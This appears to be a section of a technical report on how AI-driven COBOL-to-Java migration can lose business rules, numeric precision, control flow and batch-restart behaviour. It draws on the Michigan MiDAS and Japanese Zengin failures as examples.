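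The code in most of these tests was also easier than real legacy code. Experts who reviewed artificial COBOL for *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) found it arguably too clean, partly because it lacked the copybooks that are everywhere in working systems. However, Lei and colleagues used GPT-4o mini and an IBM model, and Colombo and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are much weaker than the models of late 2026. The newer models should miss less, but none of these studies shows how much less.

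### Writing new code from the description

An omission in a description does little harm if staff use it only as a guide to the old code. It does much more if an agent writes the new program from it. Let e be the share of rules that the description captures, and g the share of those that the new code gets right. The new program then preserves

e × g

of the old rules. If e is 92%, even a flawless code generator loses 8 rules in every 100. With direct translation there is only one share, d, for the rules that survive, because the model works from the original lines. It can still skip or misread a line, but it doesn't depend on someone having written the rule down first.

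Ahmed and Galib compared translating code through a specification with translating it directly, using eight artificial programs of 195 to 310 lines. In the first method, one AI agent extracted the rules, a second organized them into a formal specification, a third wrote Python from it, and a fourth tested the Python. The specification captured about 92% of the rules on a reference list, but with GPT-4o mini the finished code passed only 23% of the tests. Code from a single instruction to translate the source directly passed 12%. With stronger models, direct translation did better, passing 20% of the tests against 15% with GPT-4o, and 16% against 8% with GPT-5.3-Codex.

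Ahmed and Galib attribute the low scores to the step that writes the code. That fits their numbers, but the scores include some programs that didn't run at all, so they don't reliably show how often working code pays the wrong amount. The 92% may also be too high. GPT-4o suggested the rules for the reference list and one person edited them, so a rule that both overlooked doesn't count as missing.

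A more general problem is that the fourth agent writes its tests from the specification. If the specification omits the exemption for code K, the new program and its tests will omit it too, and the program will pass. Ahmed and Galib scored the finished code with separate tests, but an organization that follows the same design has to supply its own tests, based on the old system's behavior.

Direct translation, however, carries over dead code and old mistakes, and it gives staff no list of rules to review. It is safer to translate from the source and use the extracted rules for the register and for checking the result. In a mixed design such as Microsoft's newer pipeline, a wrong rule could cause the converter to mistranslate code it would otherwise have translated correctly.

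### Michigan's MiDAS

Some of an old system's rules are not in its code, because staff apply them by judgment. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency lost rules of this kind when it replaced a 30-year-old mainframe system in October 2013 with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), according to OPEN MINDS's *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). The agency wrote new rules for MiDAS, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, built them into its ready-made product. A federal judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", and the project involved no AI translation.

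A December 2020 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, describes how MiDAS handled discrepancies between the wages an employer reported and a person's claim. The system sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. By default, it classified a missed deadline as intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even if the person said the mistake was unintentional. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment. If nobody appealed within 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for the money, and the agency could then take the person's tax refunds and wages.

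Earlier questionnaires had given facts about the allegation and warned that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one left out both. Staff had also been reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences were too harsh, and CSG, a consulting firm, advised the agency to change that culture. That reluctance had protected people, and reading the mainframe code would not have revealed it. CSG also recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, but the agency let MiDAS decide cases on its own.

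Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to an online account that Cahoo no longer followed closely. A year later the agency demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Grant Bauserman did appeal a $19,910 bill in time, but the agency still took Bauserman's tax refund. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency declared its findings void three months later and returned the money.

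Stephen Geskey, who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees without success, according to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. A register of changes might not have stopped the agency, which chose these rules on purpose, but it would have recorded his objection and who overruled it. The director turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff warned that the system was finding fraud too often. That November the US Department of Labor concluded that the practice had broken federal rules. In February 2016 the state auditor reported that only 8% of appealed claims turned out to involve fraud, according to Bridge Michigan.

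The error rate depends on which cases one counts. The famous 93% figure comes from an early review of 22,427 computer-decided cases, of which the agency confirmed 1,462 as fraud. The full review in 2017 covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), which gives a reversal rate of 85%. The small-business association SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives nearly 70%. The two figures are consistent if the 85% refers only to the 40,195 cases that the computer decided alone. Investigators had worked on the other 22,589, and the State of Michigan reversed 44% of those. The total is then about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of all cases.

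The 44% is a reason for caution about human review, because staff who made fraud decisions used the same logic trees as the computer and also relied on averaged wages. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives $500 for every week, including the seven in which the person earned nothing, so an honest claim looks like fraud. Partway through the review of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had traced 72% of its reversals to averaging (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). In the state's final account, the main reason for reversals was that people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud, so a reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing.

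MiDAS also made mistakes in people's favor. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the state auditor later found the agency had set penalties too low about half the time because it had programmed the software incorrectly. People who are charged too little rarely complain, so these errors can last longer.

The agency refunded $20.8 million after the 2017 review. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could also sue the state for damages, and in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). By then the agency had hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million.

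## Keeping numbers and data the same

A team can recover every business rule in an old program and still pay people the wrong amounts, because the same formula can give different answers in COBOL and Java. COBOL has its own rules about how many digits to keep, when to drop a fraction and how to read the characters in a file. Few of these rules appear in the source code, and some depend on settings a programmer chose when compiling it, so an AI agent needs those settings as well as the code.

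Enterprise COBOL, IBM's compiler for its mainframes, and GnuCOBOL, a free compiler for ordinary computers, follow slightly different rules. A team without spare mainframe time may run the old program under GnuCOBOL to get the answers a translation should match. The translation can then match every one of them and still produce different results from the production system.

### Dropped fractions

A COBOL programmer declares an amount with a picture, a pattern of its digits. PIC 9(7)V99 means seven digits before the decimal point and two after. When a calculation produces more decimal places than the picture allows, COBOL drops the extra ones unless the statement includes the word ROUNDED. Most people expect money to round to the nearest cent, so an agent could easily add rounding that the old program never had.

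A savings account that holds $1,234.56 at 5% a year earns 1,234.56 × 0.05 ÷ 365, or $0.1691, in one day. COBOL stores this as 0.16 without ROUNDED and 0.17 with it. Truncation loses half a cent per calculation on average, while rounding errors roughly cancel out. For 10 million accounts with interest calculated daily, that half-cent difference adds up to about $18 million a year. Each customer gains or loses less than $2 a year, so few would complain. If the bank keeps the fractions of a cent through the month and drops them only when it credits the interest, the difference shrinks to about $600,000 a year.

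Rounding methods differ too. With ROUNDED, IBM's compiler rounds an exact half away from zero. C# and Python round it to the nearest even digit by default. Some programmers also use a "floor" function to drop fractions, which works for positive amounts but moves negative ones away from zero instead of toward it.

| Exact result | COBOL default | COBOL with ROUNDED | Half to even | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
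| 0.169 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| −0.169 | −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

A test on ordinary payments could miss both mistakes, since one occurs only with an exact half and the other only with a negative amount, such as a refund.

The agent can also choose the wrong number type. Java's double type uses binary floating point, which stores 1.15 as slightly less than 1.15. Multiplying it by 100 to get cents gives 114.99999999999999, and dropping the fraction leaves 114. COBOL's decimal fields give 115. Most amounts convert correctly, so tests can miss the error, and reviewers should search the translated code for every double.

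Java has an exact decimal type, BigDecimal, but new BigDecimal(1.15) starts from an approximation of 1.15. Writing new BigDecimal("1.15") avoids this. Replacing every double with BigDecimal isn't completely faithful to the original program, because COBOL has floating-point fields of its own, and IBM's compiler uses floating point for powers with fractional exponents, which turn up in loan calculations. The mainframe's traditional floating-point format differs from Java's, so the last digits may not match.

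### Precision in the middle of a calculation

A long formula produces intermediate results, and the compiler limits how many decimals each one keeps. When IBM's compiler divides, it usually keeps as many decimals as the most precise number involved, counting the result field but not the divisor. Suppose the balance, the yearly rate of 0.05 and the interest field all have two decimals, and a programmer writes:

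COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE * (RATE / 365)

The division gives 0.000137, which is 0.00 to two decimals, so the account earns nothing. If the programmer multiplies before dividing, it earns 0.16. In Java, with enough precision, both versions give 0.16. The two formulas are algebraically equivalent, so an agent tidying the code could easily swap one for the other.

A stored rate can cause a difference that is harder to notice than accounts earning no interest. Dividing 0.05 by 365 gives 0.000136986, but a field with six decimals holds 0.000136. On a balance of one million, a day's interest is then 136.00, against 136.98 at full precision. A new program that uses full precision would pay about 358 more over a year. On a balance of 1,000, both programs pay 0.13 a day, so a test with small balances shows no difference. The bank may well prefer the more precise figure, in which case the change belongs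 in the register as a correction, with a name and a date.

Compiler settings also affect the arithmetic. Under IBM's ARITH(COMPAT) setting, a decimal field can have up to 18 digits and an intermediate result up to 30. Under ARITH(EXTEND), the limit is 31 for both. GnuCOBOL keeps far more decimal places in a division, so both versions of the interest formula give 0.16. Its arithmetic-osvs option limits intermediate results in the style of an older IBM compiler, but someone has to know to turn it on.

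### Fields that are too small

In COBOL, moving 1234 into a three-digit field leaves 234. COBOL lines numbers up at the decimal point and cuts off any digits that don't fit on the left, without an error message. It fills text fields from the left, so moving 1234 into a three-character text field leaves 123. An ordinary Java integer would hold 1234 in both cases, so a program rewritten in Java would use a different value from the original.

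The lost digit is often a bug, but programmers also dropped digits on purpose, for example by moving 1998 into a two-digit field to get 98. If the new program keeps all four digits, it may write them into a record that has room for only two.

A COBOL programmer can add an ON SIZE ERROR clause to a calculation. If the result doesn't fit, the field keeps its old value and the program runs the instructions in the clause. Without the clause, adding 1 to a three-digit counter at 999 gives 000. A translator has to reproduce both behaviors, although the additions look almost the same.

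The same line of COBOL can store different numbers in a binary field, depending on a compiler setting. A three-digit binary field takes up two bytes, which can hold numbers far above 999. When a program moves 1234 into that field, IBM's compiler stores 234 under the TRUNC(STD) setting and 1234 under TRUNC(BIN). GnuCOBOL has a similar setting, binary-truncate.

Java's common int type stops at 2,147,483,647, so an amount stored in cents turns negative if it goes above $21,474,836.47. Hardly any single benefit comes near that, but the total of a large payment file easily exceeds it.

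Japan's Financial Services Agency describes failures of this sort in *金融機関のシステム障害に関する分析レポート* (2024), its report on system failures at financial institutions. At one large bank, a transaction serial number passed its upper limit, and card-loan repayments and some other transactions stopped working. Staff had misunderstood how the system assigned the numbers, so they weren't monitoring them. At another bank, staff assumed that a database upgrade would leave data types and field lengths unchanged, so they skipped the necessary tests, and online banking went down.

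The team can write one small library that reproduces how COBOL handles numbers, including the digits, decimals, truncation and sign of every field. All the translated code then has to use this library, so the agent doesn't decide how to handle numbers line by line. The resulting Java is less pleasant to read, but the team can test the rules thoroughly in one place.

### How files store numbers

The V in a COBOL PICTURE clause marks the decimal point but takes up no space in the file. In a field with two decimals, the characters 0012345 mean 123.45. If the agent overlooks the V everywhere, every amount is a hundred times too large and somebody notices on the first day. A more dangerous error is to assume two decimals everywhere when one rare type of record has three, because only the rare amounts are wrong, by a factor of ten.

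Some numbers are identifiers. Account number 0012345 becomes 12345 if the new program converts it to an integer, and another bank may not recognize the shortened number. The Financial Services Agency describes a case in which a regional bank's new system converted some account numbers incorrectly. Some incoming transfers arrived late, and others went back to the sending bank by mistake. The testers hadn't tried account numbers of every length.

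COBOL programs often save space with packed decimal, which stores two digits in each byte and the sign in the last half-byte. The sign is C for plus, D for minus and F for an unsigned number. Mainframes usually encode characters in EBCDIC, while most other computers use ASCII or an extension of it, so software that copies a file from a mainframe often converts it from one to the other. This conversion can corrupt packed numbers, because they are not text.

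For example, the amount 14.00 in a five-digit packed field consists of the bytes 01 40 0C in hexadecimal. In EBCDIC, 40 is a space, so the conversion replaces it with 20, the ASCII space, and leaves the other two bytes alone. The field now contains 01 20 0C, a valid packed number that means 12.00. Many other amounts turn into nonsense, which at least shows that something is wrong. The safe method is to convert each field according to its definition in the copybook and then compare the values, not the characters.

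Numbers that aren't packed usually store their sign in the last character. On a mainframe, −123 appears as 12L. In GnuCOBOL's default format it appears as 12s, so GnuCOBOL needs the right option to read negative amounts from a mainframe file.

### Overlapping and variable-length records

COBOL's REDEFINES clause lets a programmer give the same characters in memory two definitions. A program might treat 20261231 both as one date and as a separate year, month and day, so changing the month to 10 also changes the full date to 20261031. If an agent turns the two definitions into separate Java variables, changing the month no longer changes the full date, which stays in December. The error appears only when the program writes through one definition and reads through the other.

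COBOL tables can also vary in length, using the clause OCCURS DEPENDING ON. Suppose a record lists up to five payments of 10 characters each, followed by a bank account number. For someone with two payments, IBM's compiler puts the account number directly after the second. GnuCOBOL does this only with the odoslide option. Otherwise, it reads the account number from 30 characters further on, after the space for all five payments. An agent that gives the table a fixed length also makes the program read the account number from the wrong place. The tests will still pass if everyone in the test data has five payments.

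Many production programs don't check whether a table position exists, because the checks take time. If such a program reads the 13th of 12 monthly amounts, it gets whatever comes next in memory, which might be the total for the year. A Java rewrite stops with an error instead. The agent can remove the error by adding a 13th entry of zero, but the program will then run with a number that the old one never used.

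### Blank and invalid fields

A numeric field in an old file may contain spaces, because nobody filled it in or because a blank once had a meaning. IBM doesn't define the result of calculating with such a field. The program may treat the spaces as zero or stop with a data exception, known to mainframe staff as S0C7, and the outcome can depend on the statement, the field and the compiler version. IBM has added settings, including ZONEDATA and more recently INVDATA, partly so that programs recompiled with a newer compiler handle bad data as they did before.

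Java throws an error when asked to convert spaces to a number. The obvious fix is to catch the error and use zero, which passes a test that only checks whether the program finishes. In the invented benefits program with code K, a blank in the field for other pensions could mean that the person hasn't reported one yet. The COBOL might check IF OTHER-PENSION IS NUMERIC and send the blank cases to a clerk. If the Java version turns the blank into zero before that check, it pays the full benefit, and the person may have to return some of it later.

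IBM's *COBOL Migration Portal* recommends a "two-compile and two-test process" for customers moving between IBM compilers, to check the data while the program runs. The programmer first compiles with checks for invalid numbers and table positions switched on, fixes the problems that appear, and then compiles and tests the production version. This process is also worth doing before an AI translation, because it shows which fields contain bad data while programmers can still run the old program to see how it handles them.

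A missing value that an old system has been changed to accept can cause trouble many years later in its replacement. When one Japanese cooperative bank began issuing cash cards with biometric identification, it left some fields unset on the chips of certain cards, and programmers changed the old system to accept them. The Financial Services Agency reports that the replacement system lacked that change, so the cards stopped working in cash machines. The testers had no such cards to try. At a regional bank, the old and new systems differently handled direct debits that the bank should no longer collect, for example after a cancellation, and the new system took money from customers' accounts by mistake.

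### Dates and sort order

Many old programs store only the last two digits of a year. To handle dates from 2000 on, programmers often kept the short field and added a cutoff, such as reading 00 to 29 as the 2000s and 30 to 99 as the 1900s. With this cutoff, a birth year of 38 means 1938, but Java's current date library and Python's both read it as 2038 by default. A birth date in the future will probably be rejected and investigated. A wrong end date can be harder to notice. Java reads 98 as 2098, so a payment that should have ended in 1998 could continue until 2098.

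If the new code copies the old cutoff for two-digit years, it will preserve today's results but also an error that will appear in 2030, when the program reads 30 as 1930. The team should look for such cutoffs during translation and plan the correction separately.

Date errors can also hide records. At a large Japanese bank, an error in how the system handled dates for changes to details such as branch addresses marked some branches as invalid, so customers could not select them for transfers. According to the Financial Services Agency, the staff's first attempt to fix the data caused another failure.

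The character set also determines the order in which characters sort. EBCDIC puts lowercase letters first, then capitals, then digits, while ASCII puts digits first, then capitals, then lowercase letters. A condition such as IF PLAN-CODE > "Z" is therefore true for the code 7 on a mainframe and false on most other machines. If the original programmer used that condition to pick out the numeric plans, the translated program takes the wrong branch for everyone on those plans.

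Batch jobs that match two sorted files depend on this order too. Suppose a master file lists customer A10 and then customer 110, in the mainframe's EBCDIC order, and the night's only change is for customer 110. The old program reads A10, which sorts before 110, and moves on to the next master record, which matches. A new program that compares in ASCII order places A10 after 110, so it treats customer 110 as missing from the master file and rejects the change. The team has to re-sort every file in ASCII order or make the new program compare in EBCDIC order. COBOL programs can declare which order they use, and GnuCOBOL lets them declare EBCDIC. Databases have their own sorting rules, which the team also has to check.

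### The Zengin failure

A new platform can damage data even when the rules for using it stay the same. This happened to Japan's banks in October 2023, in a project that involved no AI translation. The Zengin system carries an average of 8.33 million payments a day between the banks, worth about 14 trillion yen, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Zengin Interbank System to Postpone Revamp to May 2028* (2024). Zengin-Net operates the system, and its contractor is the technology company NTT Data.

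Banks connect to the system through relay computers. Fourteen institutions moved from an old model, RC17, to a new one, RC23, over the long weekend of October 7 to 9. On Tuesday morning, the first business day, the relay computers failed at 10 of them. Customers of MUFG Bank, Resona Bank and others could no longer send money to other banks in real time.

The most detailed explanation is in *全銀システム障害から学ぶＩＴレジリエンス確保の要諦* (遠藤 [Endo], 2024), by a Shizuoka University professor who earlier worked on the system mergers of large banks. All 10 institutions used a function on the relay computer that added and checked an interbank fee, which it looked up through an index table. A new version of the operating system made the data larger, but the program that built the index didn't reserve enough memory for the increase. This corrupted the index, which caused an error when the fee function used the table.

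Such a change is easy to overlook because the source code can stay the same. For example, when a C program moves from a 32-bit to a 64-bit system, one common type of whole number often grows from four bytes to eight. A table of 1,000 of these numbers then needs 8,000 bytes. If another line of code still reserves only 4,000, the program can write over whatever comes next in memory. Java manages this kind of memory itself, so a translation into Java would rarely fail this way, but a rehosted program or a translation into C could.

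The people who checked the work had several chances to find the mistake. According to Endo, the person who did the detailed design took no part in the programming and didn't review how the code enlarged the memory area. The test data didn't cover enough cases, and the testers used too little real data, even though RC23 also moved the relay computers from the banks to Zengin's own centers. Nobody adequately checked the finished table during the migration. The Financial Services Agency also faults the operator for not properly checking the contractor's reviews and test coverage, and for not knowing how skilled the subcontractor's staff were.

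Staff could probably have prevented the failure most easily by looking up every fee in the finished table through the new index and comparing it with the fee on RC17. The same check would also catch a worse error. If the damaged index had pointed to valid but wrong fees, the transfers would have gone through and the banks would have charged each other incorrect amounts, possibly for months.

The Zengin relay computers had duplicates in Tokyo and Osaka, but the operator moved both sites at once, so both had the same fault. Banks tried to send their payments by file transfer or on physical media, but they first had to prepare the data and add the fee information themselves, which many hadn't practiced. By the operator's count, about 1.07 million of about 3.15 million outgoing transfers over the two days were delayed. For outgoing and incoming payments together, Asia News Network's *2-Day Japan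 bank system failure resolved; 5 million bank transactions affected* gave an early total of 5.06 million affected transactions, and Jiji Press later reported 5.6 million.

The repair took two attempts. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday, Zengin-Net decided to bypass the table and put fixed fee amounts into the program, but this required changes in too many places to finish before Wednesday's opening. At 1 p.m. on Wednesday, it decided to set every fee to zero instead, and the relay computers worked again on Thursday. Endo thinks the computers could probably have been running on Wednesday if Zengin-Net had picked the simpler repair first. A permanent repair, which calculates the fee in the program, was installed between January and March 2024.

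A week after the failure began, Zengin-Net had decided that the affected banks should cover customers' extra transfer fees, late charges and overdraft interest, and it planned to urge them to do so, according to Jiji Press' *システム障害の損害補償 手数料・遅延金など負担* (2023). Zengin-Net has since postponed the renewal of the whole system from November 2027 to May 2028, and it plans to run the existing system alongside the new one for a while.

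## Keeping order, state and overnight processing the same

A translated program can calculate every number correctly and still do the work in the wrong order, or do part of it twice. COBOL moves between pieces of code in ways that have no direct equivalent in Java. A nightly payment run also depends on job scripts, locks and database settings that are not in any program's source code.

### Falling through and jumping out

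A COBOL programmer divides a program into named paragraphs. The statement PERFORM runs a paragraph and then returns to the line after the PERFORM. If the program reaches the same paragraph any other way, it carries on into the next one, according to IBM's *Basic PERFORM statement*. Programmers call this falling through. Suppose the invented benefits program contains these paragraphs:

```
CALC-BENEFIT.
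    SUBTRACT PENSION-OFFSET FROM BENEFIT.
DEDUCT-DEBT.
    SUBTRACT DEBT-INSTALLMENT FROM BENEFIT.
WRITE-PAYMENT.
    WRITE PAYMENT-RECORD.
```

The nightly run starts at the first paragraph and falls through to the other two. The part of the program that prints estimates uses PERFORM CALC-BENEFIT, which runs only the first. An agent will usually turn each paragraph into a Java method, which returns to its caller. If the new nightly run calls calcBenefit() and writePayment() but not deductDebt(), someone repaying $50 a month gets $1,200 instead of $1,150. Nothing in CALC-BENEFIT shows that a deduction follows, so the agent has to check every way the program reaches it.

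Jumps cause the opposite problem, because the old program leaves a paragraph and doesn't come back:

```
NEXT-CLAIM.
    READ CLAIM-FILE AT END STOP RUN.
    PERFORM CHECK-CLAIM.
    PERFORM PAY-CLAIM.
    GO TO NEXT-CLAIM.
CHECK-CLAIM.
    IF CLAIM-STATUS = "S" GO TO HOLD-CLAIM.
PAY-CLAIM.
    WRITE PAYMENT-RECORD.
HOLD-CLAIM.
    WRITE HOLD-RECORD.
    GO TO NEXT-CLAIM.
```

For a suspended claim (status S), the COBOL program jumps to code that writes a hold record, then jumps to the next claim. If an agent replaces the first jump with a call to holdClaim(), that method returns to checkClaim(), which also returns, and the Java program pays the claim it has just put on hold.

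A jump like this also leaves the PERFORM unfinished. With some compilers the old return point stays active, and if the program later reaches the end of that paragraph, it can jump back to that point. Veerman and Verhoeven (2006), in *Cobol minefield detection*, call code with this kind of hazard a mine. They compiled three short programs with six compilers, none of which gave a warning. One program, in which two PERFORM ranges overlapped, printed 1 2 3 4 3 with some compilers and 1 2 3 with others, including IBM's.

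Micro Focus's COBOL compiler, which runs on ordinary computers, has a setting, *PERFORM-TYPE*, that imitates the mainframe's behavior. Sacre (2014), in *Overlapping PERFORM...THRU...EXIT*, recommended it to a customer whose program kept falling into the next paragraph instead of returning. GnuCOBOL has a similar option, perform-osvs, which a team has to turn on along with the arithmetic option.

Veerman and Verhoeven also searched five production systems with about 830,000 lines of code and found 970 mines in 93 of the 1,886 programs. At one company, a system expert was confident that all the reported cases were programming errors, often from careless copying. In another system, a section ran twice because the programmer had written EXIT, which does nothing there, instead of EXIT PROGRAM. An agent that treats EXIT as a return would remove the second run without anyone having decided to.

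It therefore makes sense to search programs for mines before translation and give any that contain them to a person. *IRONPROOF* (2026), a rule-based translator from COBOL to Python, flags every GO TO for manual review, which is safer but much more work. The five systems contained 11,346 GO TO statements.

Translation can also change how many times a loop runs. COBOL normally tests a loop's `UNTIL` condition before the first pass, so `PERFORM VARYING I FROM 1 BY -1 UNTIL I = 1` never runs the loop body. In an example from *SEDCoT* (2026), a method for translating COBOL with language models, the model translated this into a C loop that runs once.

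### Values that survive between calls

Most COBOL programs keep their variables in an area called WORKING-STORAGE. When one program calls another repeatedly during a job, the called program's variables normally keep their last values, as IBM's *Comparison of WORKING-STORAGE and LOCAL-STORAGE* explains. Suppose a subprogram numbers payments with a variable, SEQ-NO, that starts at zero and goes up by 1 on each call. Three calls number the payments 1, 2 and 3. If an AI agent makes SEQ-NO a local variable in a Java method, it resets to zero on each call. All three payments are then numbered 1, and a bank may discard two of them as duplicates.

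The obvious fix is a static field, which Java keeps for as long as the program runs. This works for the overnight job but can be dangerous for online requests. CICS, IBM's transaction monitor, handles requests from clerks and cash machines and gives each request a fresh copy of WORKING-STORAGE. A Java server shares a static field among all requests, so one claimant's calculation could use the previous claimant's pension.

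COBOL also has exceptions. A program marked INITIAL resets its variables on every call, and a CANCEL statement in the calling program resets them on the next call. An agent that reads only the subprogram won't find the CANCEL. Dialects also differ. Micro Focus' *INITIAL Clause* notes that RM/COBOL treats most subprograms as canceled when they exit.

The old program may produce different output from the same input. IBM's *PH62261* describes a defect in which a program's WORKING-STORAGE appeared to have been freed and reused, which occasionally produced incorrect output. A team should run the old program more than once on the same input before treating its output as correct.

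### File status codes

After each read or write, COBOL can put a two-character code in a status field. 00 means success, 10 means the end of the file, and 23 means that no record has the requested key. Programs often use these codes for ordinary decisions:

```
READ MASTER-FILE.
IF MASTER-STATUS = "23" PERFORM ADD-PERSON.
```

In Java, a missing record may cause an exception. If the translated code catches the exception, logs it and continues, a newly eligible person is never added to the master file. Code 02 is even easier to lose because, on a write, it means the write succeeded but another record has the same value in a secondary key, such as a bank account number. The old program might send those cases to a clerk, while a Java version that records only success or failure would pay them.

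*Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a translation from IBM's own tool. The COBOL writes a customer record and checks a response code, while the Java catches an exception instead. The researchers planted three faults in the Java, including the wrong type of exception. Their rule-based checks missed that fault. An AI judge found it but missed the other two, and still gave the translation 5 out of 7.

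### Job scripts and sorts

Each program in a batch job ends with a return code, and the job script uses it to decide what runs next. By convention, 0 means success, 4 a warning and 8 an error. A script might start the payment program like this:

```
//PAY EXEC PGM=PAYRUN,COND=(4,LT)
```

This skips the payment step if 4 is less than an earlier return code. If the validation program finds a few odd records and returns 4, the payments go out. If its totals don't match, it returns 8 and the payments don't go out.

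If a Java program catches the mismatch, logs it and finishes normally, it returns 0 and the payments go out. A crash can be worse, because an uncaught exception in a simple Java program normally gives exit code 1, which ranks below a warning under the old rule. On the mainframe, a crash stops the later steps unless the script overrides this. The new scheduler therefore needs its own rule for crashes, and someone has to test it by making the validation program crash.

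Scripts also sort files between programs, and the next program may depend on the order. Suppose a program limits each household to $2,000 a month by adding up consecutive records with the same household number. A household with payments of $1,200 and $1,000 gets $2,000 if the two records are together. If the rewritten job omits the sort and another household's record comes between them, the program starts a new total and pays $2,200.

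Even a correct sort can leave tied records in a different order. If someone changed address twice in a day, both changes have the same customer number, and the last one processed takes effect. A setting determines whether the mainframe's sort program keeps ties in their original order. The program's instructions can also drop records, remove duplicates or add up amounts, so a step that looks routine may contain a business rule. Character order also differs between machines.

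### Locks, commits and isolation

When many people and jobs use the same data, locks stop them from overwriting each other's work. CICS locks an updated record until the program commits (makes its changes permanent), according to BMC's *Using Db2 commit statements to trigger checkpoints*. Suppose an account holds $500 while a customer withdraws $100 and a job adds $2 of interest. With a lock, one update waits for the other and the balance ends at $402. Without one, both programs may read $500. If the withdrawal then writes $400 and the interest job writes $502 over it, the bank loses $100. This error occurs only when the updates overlap, so a test that runs one transaction at a time can't reveal it.

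Until a program commits, the database can undo its changes. Java's standard database connection commits after every statement unless the programmer turns that off. If a transfer fails halfway, the rewritten program could therefore take money from one account without adding it to the other, whereas the old program would have undone the withdrawal.

Better error handling can also cause incomplete work to be saved. IBM's *Designing your application for recovery* warns that if a program intercepts its own crash, Db2, IBM's mainframe database, commits the unfinished work because it receives no signal that anything went wrong. An agent that wraps the main loop in an error handler could therefore make a half-finished payment permanent when it would otherwise have been undone automatically.

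A program's isolation setting determines whether it can read changes that other programs haven't committed. The State of Nebraska's *Checkpoint / Restart Guidelines* (2016) suggest uncommitted reads for some reporting programs, because these reads need almost no locks. Programmers can choose the setting when they bind a program, a step that prepares it to use the database, so it may not appear in the COBOL source. A new version with a different setting can produce a different total from the same data.

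### A payment job that stops halfway

Restarting a failed job depends on several of these details at once. Suppose the benefits program has 900,000 payments to make. It commits every 10,000 records and saves its position in each commit. One night it crashes just after record 604,000.

The last commit was at record 600,000, so Db2 undoes the next 4,000 updates, but not the records written to an ordinary output file. The State of Nebraska's *Checkpoint / Restart Scenario* (2005) describes a solution in which the restarted program copies the output records up to the last commit into a temporary table, then rewrites the file from it. Suppose a translation saves its position correctly but leaves out this cleanup and writes payments outside the commit.

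| Moment | Payments in the old program's file | Payments in the translation's file |
|---|---|---|
| Last commit | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Crash | 604,000 | 604,000 |
| After cleanup | 600,000 | 604,000 (no cleanup) |
| End of the job | 900,000 | 904,000 |

Both versions resume at record 600,001, but the translation pays 4,000 people twice. At an average of $1,200 each, the duplicate payments total $4.8 million. The database undid the first set of updates, so it shows one payment per person, and only the file shows the duplicates.

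Counting the records in the file before sending it would catch this error. But a new design may send each payment to a message queue immediately, so the first 4,000 would already have been sent. On the mainframe, IBM provides a service that commits queue messages and Db2 updates together. A translation that moves to a separate queue and database needs another way to do this, such as giving every payment a permanent number and having the recipient refuse repeats.

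A restart could also lose payments. Java's basic file writer empties an existing file unless the programmer sets it to append. If the restarted program empties the payment file, the file ends with only 300,000 payments and 600,000 people get nothing. Restarting from a saved position also works only if the records are in the same order each time. If the new database query doesn't specify an order, the first 600,000 people on the second attempt may not be the same people as before.

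An ordinary test won't expose any of this, because the fault appears only when the job fails and restarts. A test file of 5,000 records doesn't reach the first commit at 10,000. If testers happen to stop the job exactly at a commit, such as at record 600,000, the faulty version processes nobody twice. They need to stop it at several points between commits, restart it, and compare the result with an uninterrupted run. More frequent commits also limit the damage. Nebraska's guidelines recommend one every 500 to 1,000 rows for night jobs that change data, which would keep repeats below about 1,000.

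### Why partial tests miss these errors

If an agent translates one program at a time, it may never receive the job script, the sort instructions or the database settings. Translating smaller pieces makes this worse. The IBM tool that Froimovich and colleagues studied translates each paragraph of a program separately. They point out that if each of ten paragraphs has a 90% chance of being right, the whole program has only about a 35% chance. This assumes that errors are independent and leaves out mistakes in how the paragraphs fit together.

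Teams often test on ordinary computers with substitutes for the mainframe's services. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), researchers at American Express replaced the original database with PostgreSQL and the message queue with RabbitMQ. Comparing the old and new versions of the programs exposed differences in how they ended, in control flow, in stored values and in the order of file operations, which the team then fixed. But PostgreSQL doesn't offer uncommitted reads, so this setup can't reproduce the behavior of programs that use them. The paths the tests missed also tended to depend on values that earlier parts of the program had set step by step.

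In a later American Express study of a 33,429-line program, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged the Java to check whether their tests would detect it. The tests caught all 43 deleted file writes and all 40 deleted PERFORMs in the code they reached. This is strong evidence that the tests detect missing steps, but weaker evidence that they detect repeated ones, because the comparison lists each paragraph only the first time it runs. The tests would detect a second run only if it changed the data or the calls to outside systems. The researchers also accepted only test cases that ended successfully, so the tests couldn't cover a crash and restart like the one in the payment job.

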